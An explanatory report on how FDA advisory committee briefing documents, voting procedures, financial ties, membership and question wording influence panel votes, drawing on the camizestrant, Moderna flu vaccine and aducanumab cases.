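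Shah read out the new question in her opening remarks, but people kept using the old terms. Donaldson said in his presentation that the heart problems complicated the "benefit-risk evaluation". After the meeting, AstraZeneca announced that the panel, which had voted on a narrower question, had not reached a majority in favor of the drug's "benefit risk profile" (1stOncology, *Update on FDA Advisory Committee vote on camizestrant*, 2026).

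### Which disputes counted

Three members voted yes and six voted no. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) summarizes the reasons on each side. Members who voted no stressed that the trial had not shown longer survival or established whether treating on the basis of a mutation was better than waiting for progression. Some criticized the timing of the tests or differences in later treatment. They were also unconvinced by the patients' questionnaires about symptoms and daily life, which AstraZeneca had presented as supporting evidence.

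Those who voted yes accepted the delay in progression as a benefit in itself, particularly if it postponed chemotherapy. They noted that other results were consistent with this benefit and that there was no sign of shorter survival. They also welcomed the use of blood tests to find resistance early.

Most of the reasons on both sides therefore came from the dispute over what an agreed result meant. The QT interval, the arrhythmia and the FDA's earlier advice to AstraZeneca do not appear in the summary. The change in the voting question is an obvious explanation for the missing heart disputes, since members no longer had to weigh risk, but this does not mean they thought the drug was safe. The FDA's earlier advice may be missing because the trial's design and results were the same whoever was right about it.

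Outside observers also thought the trial's design mattered most. Serebrov (2026) reported in *Unique trial strategy muddies the ODAC waters for camizestrant* that the discussion focused more on the strategy than on the drug. Analysts at the investment bank Leerink Partners wrote that panelists had not questioned the drug's underlying activity, according to BioSpace's *AstraZeneca’s breast cancer pill hit with review delay after negative adcomm vote*.

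After the vote, the FDA extended its decision deadline to review additional data, according to 1stOncology's *US FDA decision date extended for SERENA-6 filing of camizestrant*. The extension does not show whether the agency agrees with the panel.

### Moderna's flu vaccine: matching two separate documents

Seven weeks after the camizestrant meeting, the vaccine panel discussed Moderna's flu vaccine, mFlusiva. This time the company and the FDA wrote separate documents, so readers had to match up the two sides' arguments themselves.

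The FDA's reviewers had questioned the comparison with a standard-dose shot for people 65 and over. Moderna's document was due before the FDA's, so it could not contain a direct reply. A panel member who wanted Moderna's side had to search its document for any material on older participants and stronger vaccines, then decide whether it met the objection. The same was true of the reviewers' point about influenza B/Victoria.

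Readers of the camizestrant document had to do little of this work, because the FDA's objection usually came right after the claim it addressed. The two sides settled one point before the meeting. AstraZeneca had labeled a chart as showing patients whose doctors had found the mutation during their first treatment. The FDA objected that doctors outside trials look for the mutation only after that treatment has stopped working. AstraZeneca corrected the title, and the FDA replaced its objection with a statement of agreement.

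The main flu dispute was also about what an agreed result meant, and it depended on the comparison group too. Yet all nine voting members backed Moderna's vaccine. The voting questions may explain part of the difference. The vaccine panel voted on whether the benefits outweighed the risks, which can be true of a flu vaccine that is no better than a high-dose shot. A member could therefore share the reviewers' doubt and still vote yes, whereas a member of the camizestrant panel who shared the FDA's doubt about switching early had little choice but to vote no.

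## Is one combined document better than two separate ones?

The FDA's oncology center introduced the combined document so that panel members would not have to match up two separate accounts. The idea came from the Assessment Aid, a template the center was already testing in cancer drug reviews. The template let FDA staff add their conclusions to a sponsor's analysis while keeping the two distinct. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Assessment Aid May Spell The End Of Dueling Advisory Committee* (2018) suggested that it could become the basis for a single panel document. The center first tried a combined document at a cancer panel meeting on December 17, 2019, and named the initiative Project Point/Counterpoint. By December 2024 it had used the format for 13 products or topics at eight meetings, according to FDA's *Project Point/Counterpoint*.

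That month the FDA published its draft guidance on combined documents. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, according to the agency's web page for it, FDA's *Combined Food and Drug Administration and Sponsor Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Briefing* (2024). It sets out these steps:

1. The sponsor tells the FDA that it is interested, ideally when the two first discuss a panel meeting.
2. The FDA sends a blank template within two weeks of deciding that a panel will discuss the product.
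3. The sponsor fills in its sections, using at most 35 pages plus 20 pages of appendices, and submits them at least eight weeks before the meeting.
4. The review team completes its own review of the application, then adds its assessment of each issue in separate sections.
5. The sponsor sees the FDA's sections only when the document is final.

The FDA does not edit the sponsor's text, and the sponsor cannot edit the FDA's. They do not exchange drafts or discuss the content while writing. A sponsor may ask how to complete its sections, but it does not see the agency's answers in advance.

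The FDA's case for the format is mostly about convenience. A combined document puts the two positions together and describes the trial's design, endpoints and eligibility criteria only once. This is sensible, but the FDA cites no evidence in the draft guidance that committee members understand a combined document better or reach better judgments with it.

### Why sponsors decline

The combined document is voluntary, though the FDA has pressed sponsors to accept it. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Expects Joint AdComm Briefing Document, Oncology Chief Says* reports that Richard Pazdur, then director of the agency's oncology center, told a cancer panel meeting that sponsors who declined should be ready to explain why. Gede replied that it was unfair to stigmatize these sponsors, because they had practical reasons for declining.

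The deadline is one reason a sponsor might prefer a separate document. For the camizestrant meeting on April 30, 2026, the deadline for a combined document, eight weeks ahead, was March 5, whereas a separate document would have been due on March 31. A sponsor that agrees to the combined format therefore has almost four fewer weeks to address problems that come up late in the review. The page limit is another reason, because a sponsor that does not yet know the FDA's objections has to guess which weaknesses to cover.

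Gede also objects that the FDA can answer the sponsor's claims but the sponsor cannot answer back. This is a weaker argument for separate documents, because the sponsor cannot reply to the FDA in a separate document either. However, the combined format puts the FDA's answer directly below the sponsor's claim, so the agency has the last word on every issue.

Gede proposes that drug companies and the FDA exchange drafts and comment on them, as device makers already do. The FDA's neurology office exchanged drafts with Biogen in 2020, when the two prepared a combined document on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Critics of combined documents now cite that case as a warning.

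### Two identical trials, two different results

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Scientists disagreed about whether removing amyloid would help patients. The consumer group Public Citizen counted 22 earlier drugs that had targeted amyloid and failed (*Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab*, 2020).

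Biogen ran two trials of the same design, Study 301 and Study 302, with about 1,650 patients in each. Both compared a low dose and a high dose with a placebo. The main endpoint was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale that measures how much dementia has affected a patient's thinking and daily life.

In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials. Independent monitors had analyzed the data available in December 2018, when the trials were about half complete, and estimated that each dose had less than a 20% chance of success. Biogen then analyzed a larger set that included data collected between December and March. In Study 302, patients on the high dose had declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo. If the drug did nothing, a difference at least that large would occur about 1% of the time. In Study 301, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

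Biogen and the FDA's neurology reviewers concluded that Study 302's result was correct and looked for reasons why Study 301 had failed. One explanation was the dose. Biogen at first gave a lower dose to patients with a gene variant that made a particular side effect more likely. By the time it raised their dose, Study 301 had enrolled more of its patients than Study 302 had, so fewer people in Study 301 received the full course. The reviewers also pointed to a few patients in the high-dose group of Study 301 whose disease had progressed unusually fast.

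Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, thought this reasoning assumed what it was supposed to prove. If researchers search Study 301 for patients who resemble those in Study 302, they have already decided which trial to believe. He also calculated that if a drug has no effect and each of two trials has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, nearly double the rate for a single trial. Anyone who then treats the better trial as the only one will probably overestimate the drug's effect.

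Massie had another explanation for the positive result. Patients on placebo had declined faster in Study 302 than in Study 301 after Biogen changed the dose, which could have made the drug look better by comparison. Craig Mallinckrodt of Biogen replied at the panel meeting that the difference had very little effect, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. Massie wanted Biogen to run another trial to completion.

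### A year of joint analysis

The FDA had begun working on these data with Biogen before the company submitted an application. In May 2019 Billy Dunn, who led the agency's neurology office, discussed the stopped trials with Biogen's head of research at a conference. After a formal meeting in June, the agency and the company set up a working group to analyze the results together. They had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the following year, according to a staff report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). Nobody knows the full number because the FDA did not keep complete records.

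The FDA's Office of Medical Policy later investigated these contacts, and the House committees published part of its internal review in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). The statisticians had helped with the working group's first task, establishing whether stopping the trials early had made the data impossible to interpret, but they took little part in the next stage, when the group tried to explain Study 301. Massie told the investigators that the neurology team had said the statisticians were no longer needed. The neurology reviewer suggested the statisticians might have been uncomfortable with such exploratory work.

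In September 2019, at a meeting the neurology team did not attend, Massie told colleagues in the biostatistics office that the evidence did not meet the FDA's standard for effectiveness. The next month, the FDA told Biogen that the data pointed toward full approval. The investigators found no evidence that the two offices discussed their opposite conclusions at that time.

Biogen completed its application in July 2020. The neurology office said it did not understand how deep the disagreement was until it received Massie's written review, about 10 days before the panel's papers were due. The statisticians said they had raised the same issues at formal meetings with Biogen. Both accounts may be true, since the neurology team had apparently taken the earlier comments as a statistician's normal caution about exploratory analyses.

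### The document the panel received

The combined document was 139 pages long, and Biogen seems to have written most of it. Biogen gave 18 pages to the positive trial and four to the negative one. The FDA commented in boxes of between one sentence and one page, and in most of them it agreed with the company. After the section on the positive trial, for example, the FDA wrote that it "agrees that the results of Study 302 are highly persuasive".

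Massie's review was in an appendix that started on page 247 of the file, after another appendix of more than 100 pages in which a neurology reviewer supported the drug. Public Citizen complained that the FDA's boxes contained no hint of his criticisms. The statisticians had not expected a combined document. They first saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after the neurology office and Biogen had started writing it. The neurology office made several changes in response to their comments, but the FDA's investigators found that the document still did not appear to give the two views equal weight.

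Biogen, by contrast, saw drafts of the FDA's responses and got advice on its own sections. On October 9, 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph they had written for the agency's response into the company's section, and Biogen did. A panel member reading it would have taken it for the company's argument, with no way of knowing that the FDA had written it.

### How the panel voted

The panel met online, without video, on November 6, 2020. Only Dunn presented for the FDA at the meeting. The agency had posted a recorded talk by Massie two days before the meeting. At a normal meeting, he would have presented his dissent that morning, according to Pink Sheet's *Flaws Of ‘Virtual’ Advisory Committees Highlighted At Aducanumab Panel*.

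Some members found it hard to tell the FDA's perspective from Biogen's, as Oakes (2020) reported in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the panel, called the presentation "terrifically one-sided" and objected that Massie had not spoken. He compared Biogen's analysis to firing a shotgun at a barn and then painting a target around the holes.

The panel voted yes, no or uncertain on four questions. The vote counts come from Oakes and from Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee's Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* (2020).

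| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard for Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a small early trial, provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the studies, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

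The first question asked members to ignore the negative trial, which they also had to do to accept the document's argument. Michael Gold, the nonvoting industry representative, said he did not see how anyone could separate two trials with identical designs.

### Approval, resignations and withdrawal from the market

The FDA's senior staff were also unconvinced. In March and April 2021, the neurology reviewers and the statisticians argued their cases before an internal council. The agency's clinical pharmacologists sided with the neurology reviewers, but most council members thought the evidence fell short of the standard for ordinary approval, and they generally recommended another trial.

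One senior official suggested accelerated approval instead, which the FDA can use for a serious disease when a drug improves a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The agency chose the reduction in amyloid as the surrogate. At the panel meeting, however, Dunn had said that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", so members had never considered whether it was a good one, and the FDA did not ask them. Several senior officials, including Pazdur, supported accelerated approval at a meeting on April 26, and the director of the biostatistics office dissented.

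The FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval on June 7, 2021. In a memo to the panel's chair that day, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, Dunn (2021) said that the panel's doubts about the conflicting trials had led the agency to take another look at that route. Biogen would have to run another trial to confirm that patients benefited.

Three panel members resigned within weeks. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and later halved it, but several major hospitals and insurers refused to provide or cover the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance program that covers most older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. The next month Biogen told investors it was eliminating most of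 the drug's commercial operation. Sales from approval through September 2022 totaled $7.5 million, according to BioPharma Dive.

### What the investigations concluded

The FDA's investigators finished their internal review on May 30, 2021, eight days before the approval. They found nothing inappropriate in the contacts with Biogen before it applied. The collaboration had gone beyond the norm in some respects, but they thought the need for an Alzheimer's treatment justified it. However, they criticized the combined document, which they said "was not an appropriate approach in this instance" because the agency's offices disagreed with each other. They recommended using the format only when the FDA had a unified view of the data.

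The House committees were more critical. They concluded that the FDA and Biogen had worked together inappropriately on the document and had failed to represent the different views within the agency. They recommended that the FDA establish a protocol for combined documents. In response, the FDA told BioPharma Dive that its internal review had found the contacts appropriate and that it had started making the recommended changes to combined documents. Biogen said it stood by the integrity of its actions.

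The committees also said that the FDA had previously used combined documents only for cancer drugs and "under circumstances of broad consensus". The consensus that matters is among the FDA's own reviewers. Oncology staff told the internal investigators that the format would not be ideal when those reviewers disagreed. The phrase would be an odd description of the oncology project if it meant consensus between the agency and the sponsor, because *Oncology Pilot To Highlight Disagreements Between US FDA And Sponsor For Advisory* (Rawson, 2019) described the project's aim as highlighting disagreements between them.

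### How much was the format to blame?

If Biogen and the FDA had written separate documents, the panel would probably have received two in favor of the drug, with Massie's review at the back of one. The FDA's neurology office would still have led the writing of the agency's document, and it had spent a year analyzing the data with Biogen and had reached the same conclusion. Separate documents would have made it clearer who wrote what, but they would not have made the office independent of an analysis it had helped produce.

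The exchange of drafts also made the combined document's labels unreliable, because FDA staff moved a paragraph of their own into Biogen's section. Readers have no other way to tell the two authors apart. The oncology center's rules would have prohibited moving the paragraph. The camizestrant document used the same format under those rules, and readers could easily see where the FDA disagreed with AstraZeneca. This is only one comparison, between very different drugs, but it suggests that a combined document can keep the two positions distinct.

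The format contributed to the problem with the dissent. The template has a place under each issue for the FDA's position, and in 2020 the agency had more than one. The boxes presented the neurology office's view as the FDA's, although most of the internal council rejected that office's conclusion five months later. The order of the document also put Massie at a disadvantage, because he objected mainly to the whole attempt to explain away Study 301, and that objection is hard to make in short replies to one analysis after another. Still, the FDA could have given the statisticians their own box under each issue, and using a separate document would not have stopped it from leaving them out of the main text.

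The panel rejected the drug anyway, which is evidence against the idea that a one-sided document will win over its readers. Members had Massie's review, and at least three thanked him for it. Pink Sheet suggested that Dunn's presentation had backfired because it sounded to members as if he was repeating Biogen's case and almost trying to hide the dissent. But the same article noted that Emerson and Caleb Alexander, an epidemiologist, had dominated the discussion. A panel without a biostatistician who had studied the appendix might have been easier to persuade. The document also doesn't explain the eventual approval well, since the FDA relied on an argument it had never put to the panel.

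### Should other panels use it?

Pazdur wanted to make combined documents standard for cancer panels. Alexander considers them risky and cites the aducanumab case, according to Pink Sheet's *Point-Counterpoint*. At the aducanumab meeting, he had complained of "an extraordinary amount of explaining around the contrary findings". Peter Stein, then director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, expected most offices outside oncology to keep separate documents.

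The 2024 draft guidance addresses part of Alexander's concern. Its ban on discussion between the two sides seems intended to distinguish the oncology format from the Aduhelm document, as Pink Sheet's *Point/Counterpoint* observed. If sponsors and reviewers follow the ban, Pazdur's version is considerably safer than the one Alexander experienced.

The FDA's draft guidance does not mention disagreement among the agency's own reviewers, even though FDA investigators recommended in 2021 that the agency use a combined document only when its reviewers agreed. That recommendation is hard to follow because a sponsor ideally asks for a combined document when it first discusses a panel with the FDA, which can be before the agency has received the application. At that point nobody can know whether the statisticians and physicians will reach the same conclusion. If they do not, the FDA could return to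 separate documents, but it would still have to decide where in its own document to put the dissent.

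## What influences how panel members vote?

The aducanumab panel voted against the drug, although most of the briefing document supported it. The flu panel voted unanimously for Moderna's vaccine after the FDA's reviewers questioned its comparison group. Briefing documents are therefore only one influence on a vote, and perhaps not the main one. Researchers have studied several others, usually by counting votes in the FDA's published transcripts. They know much more about voting order than about what members read beforehand.

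Something that sways one panel member will usually change only the margin of the vote, though it can decide a close one. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, collected 803 questions on which panels voted between 2007 and 2020. About 39% of the votes were unanimous, and on average 86% of members were on the winning side. On a panel of 13, that is roughly 11 votes to 2, and five members would have to change sides to reverse the result.

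### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until 2007, members generally voted aloud, one after another, so the last to vote had heard everybody else's choice. That August the FDA published draft guidance recommending simultaneous voting. The final version, *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), explained that members voting in turn might follow a trend in the earlier votes, perhaps without realizing it, and that a passionate audience could make this worse. The agency did not want secret ballots because it thought the public should be able to connect each opinion with a named expert. Members now vote at the same time, usually by pressing a button, and explain their votes afterwards.

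*Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2015) compared votes on 202 questions at six committees before and after the change. Unanimous votes became less common, and large majorities with a few dissenters became more common. Urfalino and Costa suggested that members felt less pressure to conform, but a simple comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes.

In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2021), Newham and Midjord analyzed 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs and biologics from 1996 to 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. After adjustment for the committee, the type of question and other factors, a member voting in turn was about 6 percentage points more likely to agree with the previous voter.

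Members may have agreed more before 2007 because they copied each other or because the drugs were easier to judge. Newham and Midjord tried to separate the two explanations with a mathematical model in which every member forms a private judgment of the product and some members, called herd types, also learn from the votes before theirs. They used the simultaneous votes, when nobody could copy, to help estimate how reliable private judgments are, and the order of the earlier votes to estimate how far members followed one another. They estimated that private judgments are wrong about 20% of the time, that a member needs to be about 58% sure before voting yes, and that about half of members are herd types.

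Herding can start after just two votes, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a herd type initially gives a drug a 50% chance of working, then privately concludes that it does not work. If her judgments are right 80% of the time, she now puts the chance at 20%. Suppose she also considers each earlier vote as reliable as her own judgment. If one member has already voted yes, that vote cancels out her judgment and returns her to 50%, so she votes no. If two have voted yes, she reaches 80% and votes yes. The next member may then count her vote as a third independent opinion in favor of the drug, even though she privately disagreed with the other two.

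Newham and Midjord simulated panels under both systems and estimated that about 9% of the votes cast in turn were the opposite of what the member would otherwise have chosen, or a little over one vote on a panel of 13. Majorities shrank less than the change in unanimity suggests. In the real data, the winning side averaged 87% of the vote under the old system and 84% under the new one, a difference of less than half a vote. Voting in turn seems mostly to have hidden dissent, though an early run of votes could still have changed the outcome of a close decision.

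*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, found a similar drop in unanimity, from about 45% of questions to 26%. But in its statistical analysis, broader discussion before the vote accounted for about half of the drop. Members who cannot hear their colleagues' votes and reasons before voting have to ask for their views earlier. The researchers measured the breadth of each discussion with software that maps words as points, placing those with similar meanings close together, and calculated how widely the meeting's words were spread. The spread increased after 2007. Members also shared the speaking time more equally and directed more of their questions to one another.

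The same researchers found that after the switch, panels recommended a smaller proportion of drugs that later left the market or received a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety warning. This is better evidence of improvement than a change in unanimity, because a panel can disagree more without judging better. It is still weak evidence that the switch caused the improvement, because no group of panels kept the old system for comparison and Congress limited the number of members with financial conflicts in the same year. Problems have also had less time to emerge with newer drugs, so the result depends on how long the researchers followed each drug.

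Even the date of the switch is uncertain. The researchers used the transcripts to date it to August 1, 2007. But according to Citeline's *On Your Mark, Get Set, Vote!*, the FDA used a December 11 meeting of its heart and kidney drugs panel as a trial run for the newly announced procedure. Citeline's *Stand Up and Be Counted* suggested that not everyone knew about the change. If some panels switched late, a comparison of the two periods probably understates the effect of voting order.

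### What members learn at the meeting

Broniatowski and Magee found that members of an FDA panel on heart and circulatory devices were more likely to end up in the minority when their assigned turn to speak came later, as RAPS (2013) reported. They studied transcripts and approval votes from 1997 to 2005 that were not unanimous. The pattern held whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously. If members simply followed earlier speakers, those who spoke late would have joined the majority more often.

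One possible reason is that early speakers set the terms of the discussion, so concerns raised late get less attention. The result does not contradict the evidence of herding, because Broniatowski and Magee left out unanimous votes and so excluded every meeting at which the late speakers had gone along with everyone else. They also studied who lost, which does not show whether a different speaking order would have changed which side won.

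Canen and Iaryczower examined what FDA and sponsor speakers tell panel members. They trained a program on members' explanations of their votes to identify words associated with yes and no votes, and then scored what the presenters had said. Presenters' answers to questions tended to be more informative and less favorable to approval than their prepared presentations. FDA speakers tended to provide more relevant information than sponsor speakers did.

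Canen and Iaryczower built a model in which panel members update their beliefs after each answer and decide when to stop asking questions. In the model, halving or eliminating question time generally made correct recommendations much less likely. They concluded that questioning both sides adds significant value beyond the research materials alone.

That conclusion is a reason to doubt that a pair of documents could replace a meeting, but the model includes no measure of what the documents said. It assigns each committee one baseline belief for all its questions, whether the FDA's document was critical or favorable. The model also estimates which votes were "correct" rather than using records of how the products later performed. The researchers measured accuracy, so they did not establish how many past majorities would have gone the other way.

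### Financial ties

Panels need leading specialists, and companies pay many of the same people for advice and research. Lurie and colleagues (JAMA, 2006) studied drug panels from 2001 to 2004 and found a weak relationship between certain kinds of financial ties and members' votes. Removing the members with conflicts of interest would not have changed the outcome at any meeting they studied. In 2024 testimony for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, the advocacy group he led, Lurie called the relationship "small".

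Pham-Kanter (2014) compared the votes and reported interests of 1,379 drug panel members. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor were more likely to vote for its product than members with no ties. Members who also had ties to the sponsor's competitors showed no clear bias. This pattern is consistent with financial ties influencing votes, because a member with ties to several rival companies has no obvious reason to favor one of them.

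Other researchers have reached different results, partly because they defined conflicts of interest differently. ERG, a consulting firm, extended the 2006 study to device and biologics panels and found that members tended to vote against their financial interests. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition, and a link in the opposite direction when it used a broader one. Expertise and other personal characteristics predicted votes better than conflicts did under either definition.

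The influence of money on votes is hard to separate from the influence of expertise, because expertise attracts money. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) describes an attempt to separate them using a model that estimates each member's skill and bias. Members with financial ties were more likely to vote for both good and bad drugs, but they seemed somewhat better at telling the two apart. If this is right, excluding these members removes some knowledge along with some bias.

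Members with declared conflicts now have little chance to change a majority, because few of them vote. In Newham and Midjord's data, members who needed a conflict waiver cast 24% of the votes when panels voted in turn and 1% after panels stopped doing so in 2007.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found few waivers too. Its report *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) covers 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA invited about 29 members to each. Across all the meetings, its conflict reviews led to 15 recusals. It granted one waiver for a financial conflict, and seven times it authorized a member to take part despite a relationship that might make the member look partial. These eight cases average about one for every two meetings, so those members' votes alone could have reversed only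 a very close result.

GAO studied the conflict reviews but did not test how these members voted. Outside researchers would struggle to test this, because ethics rules generally prohibit the FDA from disclosing the authorizations. GAO mainly criticized the FDA for not publicly explaining how it decides what counts as a conflict, more than 13 years after a law required it to issue guidance.

### Permanent and temporary members

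The FDA can influence a vote more directly through its choice of members. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 88 panel drug reviews. Half of the voters were permanent members, who serve for several years, and half were temporary members the FDA brought in for the particular meeting.

The researchers worked out what each group would have recommended on its own and compared both recommendations with what the FDA later did. In 18 of the 88 reviews, only one group's recommendation matched the FDA's action, so the two groups must have reached different results in about a fifth of reviews, counting a tie as a different result. The temporary members were more favorable in 12 of the 18. That imbalance could easily be chance, but the number of disagreements suggests that the mix of members matters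 more often than most of the other influences here.

A panel on a rare disease needs temporary members who treat it, and they may judge a drug differently because they know the patients or the alternatives. A difference in how temporary members vote therefore does not show that the FDA chooses them to get the answer it wants. Chaudhry and colleagues could not account for differences in expertise, or for members influencing one another before the vote.

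### Speakers at the public hearing

Most panels also hear from patients, doctors and advocates before they vote. Rand and colleagues studied 161 drug panel meetings from 2015 to 2023, and 155 of them had public speakers. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* (2025) reports that the researchers counted 1,481 testimonies from 1,217 people, most of them in favor of approval. According to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*, 43% of speakers reported a conflict of interest.

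Members therefore hear from an unrepresentative group, but this does not mean that the speakers change members' minds. *Do Public Hearing Participants Influence Outcomes of FDA Advisory Committee Meetings?*, by 3D Communications, the firm where Gede works, compares speakers' support for approval with the panel's main vote on benefit and risk. The firm classified each hearing as positive if more than half of the speakers supported approval, neutral if exactly half did, and negative if fewer than half did.

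Even a close match between public testimony and panel votes would be difficult to interpret. If a drug works, patients who did well on it are easier to find, and members also tend to vote for it. Most speakers support approval whatever the panel decides, so there are few hearings with mostly negative testimony for comparison. Counting speakers also gives a patient's account of side effects the same weight as a specialist's criticism of the trial. No study has established that public testimony reversed a majority, though a member who already finds the decision difficult may be open to it.

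### The wording of the voting question

In its 2008 guidance on voting, the FDA tells staff to avoid leading questions, double negatives and unnecessary qualifiers. Members should be able to ask what a question means before they vote, but not during the vote. The questions should also appear in the briefing materials "to the extent possible". The camizestrant panel received a draft question in its briefing document but voted on a narrower one.

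Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, tested whether some kinds of question are harder to answer. They read the explanations that members of the cancer panel gave for 990 votes between 2008 and 2022, and noted any sign of reluctance or inner conflict. Members expressed difficulty in only 92 of them, or 9%. The rate depended on the question:

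| Question | Estimated chance that a member expressed difficulty |
|---|---|
| Should the FDA approve the drug? | 4% |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 9% |
| Does the drug need a randomized trial? | 15% |
| Should the FDA withdraw or maintain an approved use? | 19% |

The first two questions sound almost the same, but members found the second harder. One member said that the drug worked and that the FDA should approve it, then complained about having to vote on benefit and risk. Such a member might vote differently on the two questions. But Greenberg and colleagues measured difficulty, not whether the wording changed the result. Members who struggled were about as likely as others to vote for the sponsor. The questions also concerned different drugs, and a question about withdrawal may be hard because taking a drug away from patients is a hard decision, however the FDA words it.

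*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* controlled for question wording in its analysis of unanimity. The odds of a unanimous vote were about 2.5 times as high for positively worded questions, such as whether the sponsor had shown that a product was safe, as for questions about concerns. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance, and it concerns agreement among members, not which side won. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* noted that the wording of questions on the same regulatory issue varied substantially, and left its effect on votes to future research.

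Nobody knows how many majorities depended on how the question was worded. To find out, the FDA could write two versions of a question and randomly assign each member to vote on one before the official vote. Asking everyone both versions would be easier, but members might change their second answer to be consistent with their first.

### Do the briefing documents affect votes?

No published study appears to have measured the content or tone of the FDA's briefing documents and compared it with votes. The nearest evidence comes from Newham and Midjord, who used the FDA's presentations and opening remarks to score the reviewers' position as favorable, unfavorable or neither. They needed the score to analyze voting order, not to measure the reviewers' influence.

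Compared with the middle category, members were 18 percentage points more likely to vote yes when the reviewers were favorable and 14 points less likely when the reviewers were unfavorable. These estimates adjust for the committee, the type of question, priority review and several other factors. The total gap of about 33 points equals about four votes on a panel of 13, enough to turn a 9–4 majority in favor into an 8–5 majority against. None of the studies of voting order or financial ties found an effect on majorities nearly that large.

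But the gap does not show that members followed the reviewers, because a weak drug would attract both critical reviews and negative votes even if no member listened to the FDA. For example, if panels voted on 50 strong drugs and 50 weak ones without seeing the FDA's assessment, an average of 80% of members might vote for a strong drug and 30% for a weak one. If the reviewers, working separately, were favorable about 45 of the strong drugs and five of the weak ones, drugs with favorable reviews would get 75% of the vote on average, and those with critical reviews would get 35%. That gap of 40 points would be larger than the one in the real data, even though the reviews had no influence on the votes.

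The way Newham and Midjord scored the reviews makes this problem worse. They gave a review the top score for effectiveness if the FDA said that every trial had met all its main endpoints, so the score largely measures how well the trials went.

Researchers could reduce the problem, but not remove it, by comparing products with similar trial results and different FDA reviews. The reviewers have data on individual patients and may be critical because of a flaw that the headline figures don't show. A good panel might notice the same flaw on its own. Even if the reviewers did persuade members, it would be hard to know whether they did so in their briefing document or in their presentation at the meeting.

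It is unclear how closely members read the briefing documents. The FDA's timetable gives them at least two weeks with the documents, but a former director of its drug center wrote, in a publication from RAPS, that members with full-time jobs have only days to get through a sponsor's briefing book and assess years of data. Surveys have mostly covered other topics, such as members' views on voting. *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, from the Federation of American Scientists, draws on interviews with 30 current and former members about how their committees voted and how important voting was, and 87% gave it the highest rating. It also cites a larger survey by 3D Communications, in which 95% of more than 400 members wanted to keep votes on benefit and risk.

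A respondent to that survey, by 3D Communications (2024), commented that panels need biostatisticians with clinical trial experience. The aducanumab meeting supports this, but one meeting cannot show how often members read as far as the appendices, or whether they start with the sponsor's document or the FDA's. No published survey appears to have settled either point.

The belief that two documents lead to better votes than one is untested. No one has randomly assigned panel members to read one document or two and compared their votes. The cancer panel has used both separate and combined documents, but sponsors choose between them. Confident sponsors might be more willing to accept a combined document, and their drugs might also do better with the panel, so a difference in votes might not come from the format. There would also be few cases to compare.

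### The July 2026 vote on peptides

In July 2026 an FDA panel voted narrowly to recommend letting compounding pharmacies, which make medicines for individual patients, use four peptides as ingredients (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and these four had become popular with wellness influencers. The panel considered KPV and TB-500 for wound healing, BPC-157 for ulcerative colitis and MOTs-C for weight loss. Nobody had rigorously tested the peptides for these purposes, and the FDA had restricted them three years earlier because of safety concerns.

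The panel was advising on a list of permitted ingredients, not deciding whether a sponsor had met the standard for a new drug. A member could accept thin evidence for the list and still vote against approving the same substance as a drug. Members may also have reasoned that people were already taking the peptides and that a pharmacy was a safer source than the alternatives. The FDA's concerns from 2023 don't establish what its staff thought in 2026. The majority rejected the staff's advice if the staff still opposed the peptides in writing, but the vote may have followed the staff's document closely if they had softened their position.

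Close votes have been unusual for the FDA's committee on compounding. Of the 59 questions that Canen and Iaryczower recorded for it, about half ended in a unanimous vote, and the winning side averaged 90% of the vote. Canen and Iaryczower counted 92% of the results as favorable. This isn't the share of substances the committee backed, because when a question concerned an FDA proposal, they counted agreement with the agency as favorable even if the agency wanted to keep a substance off the list.

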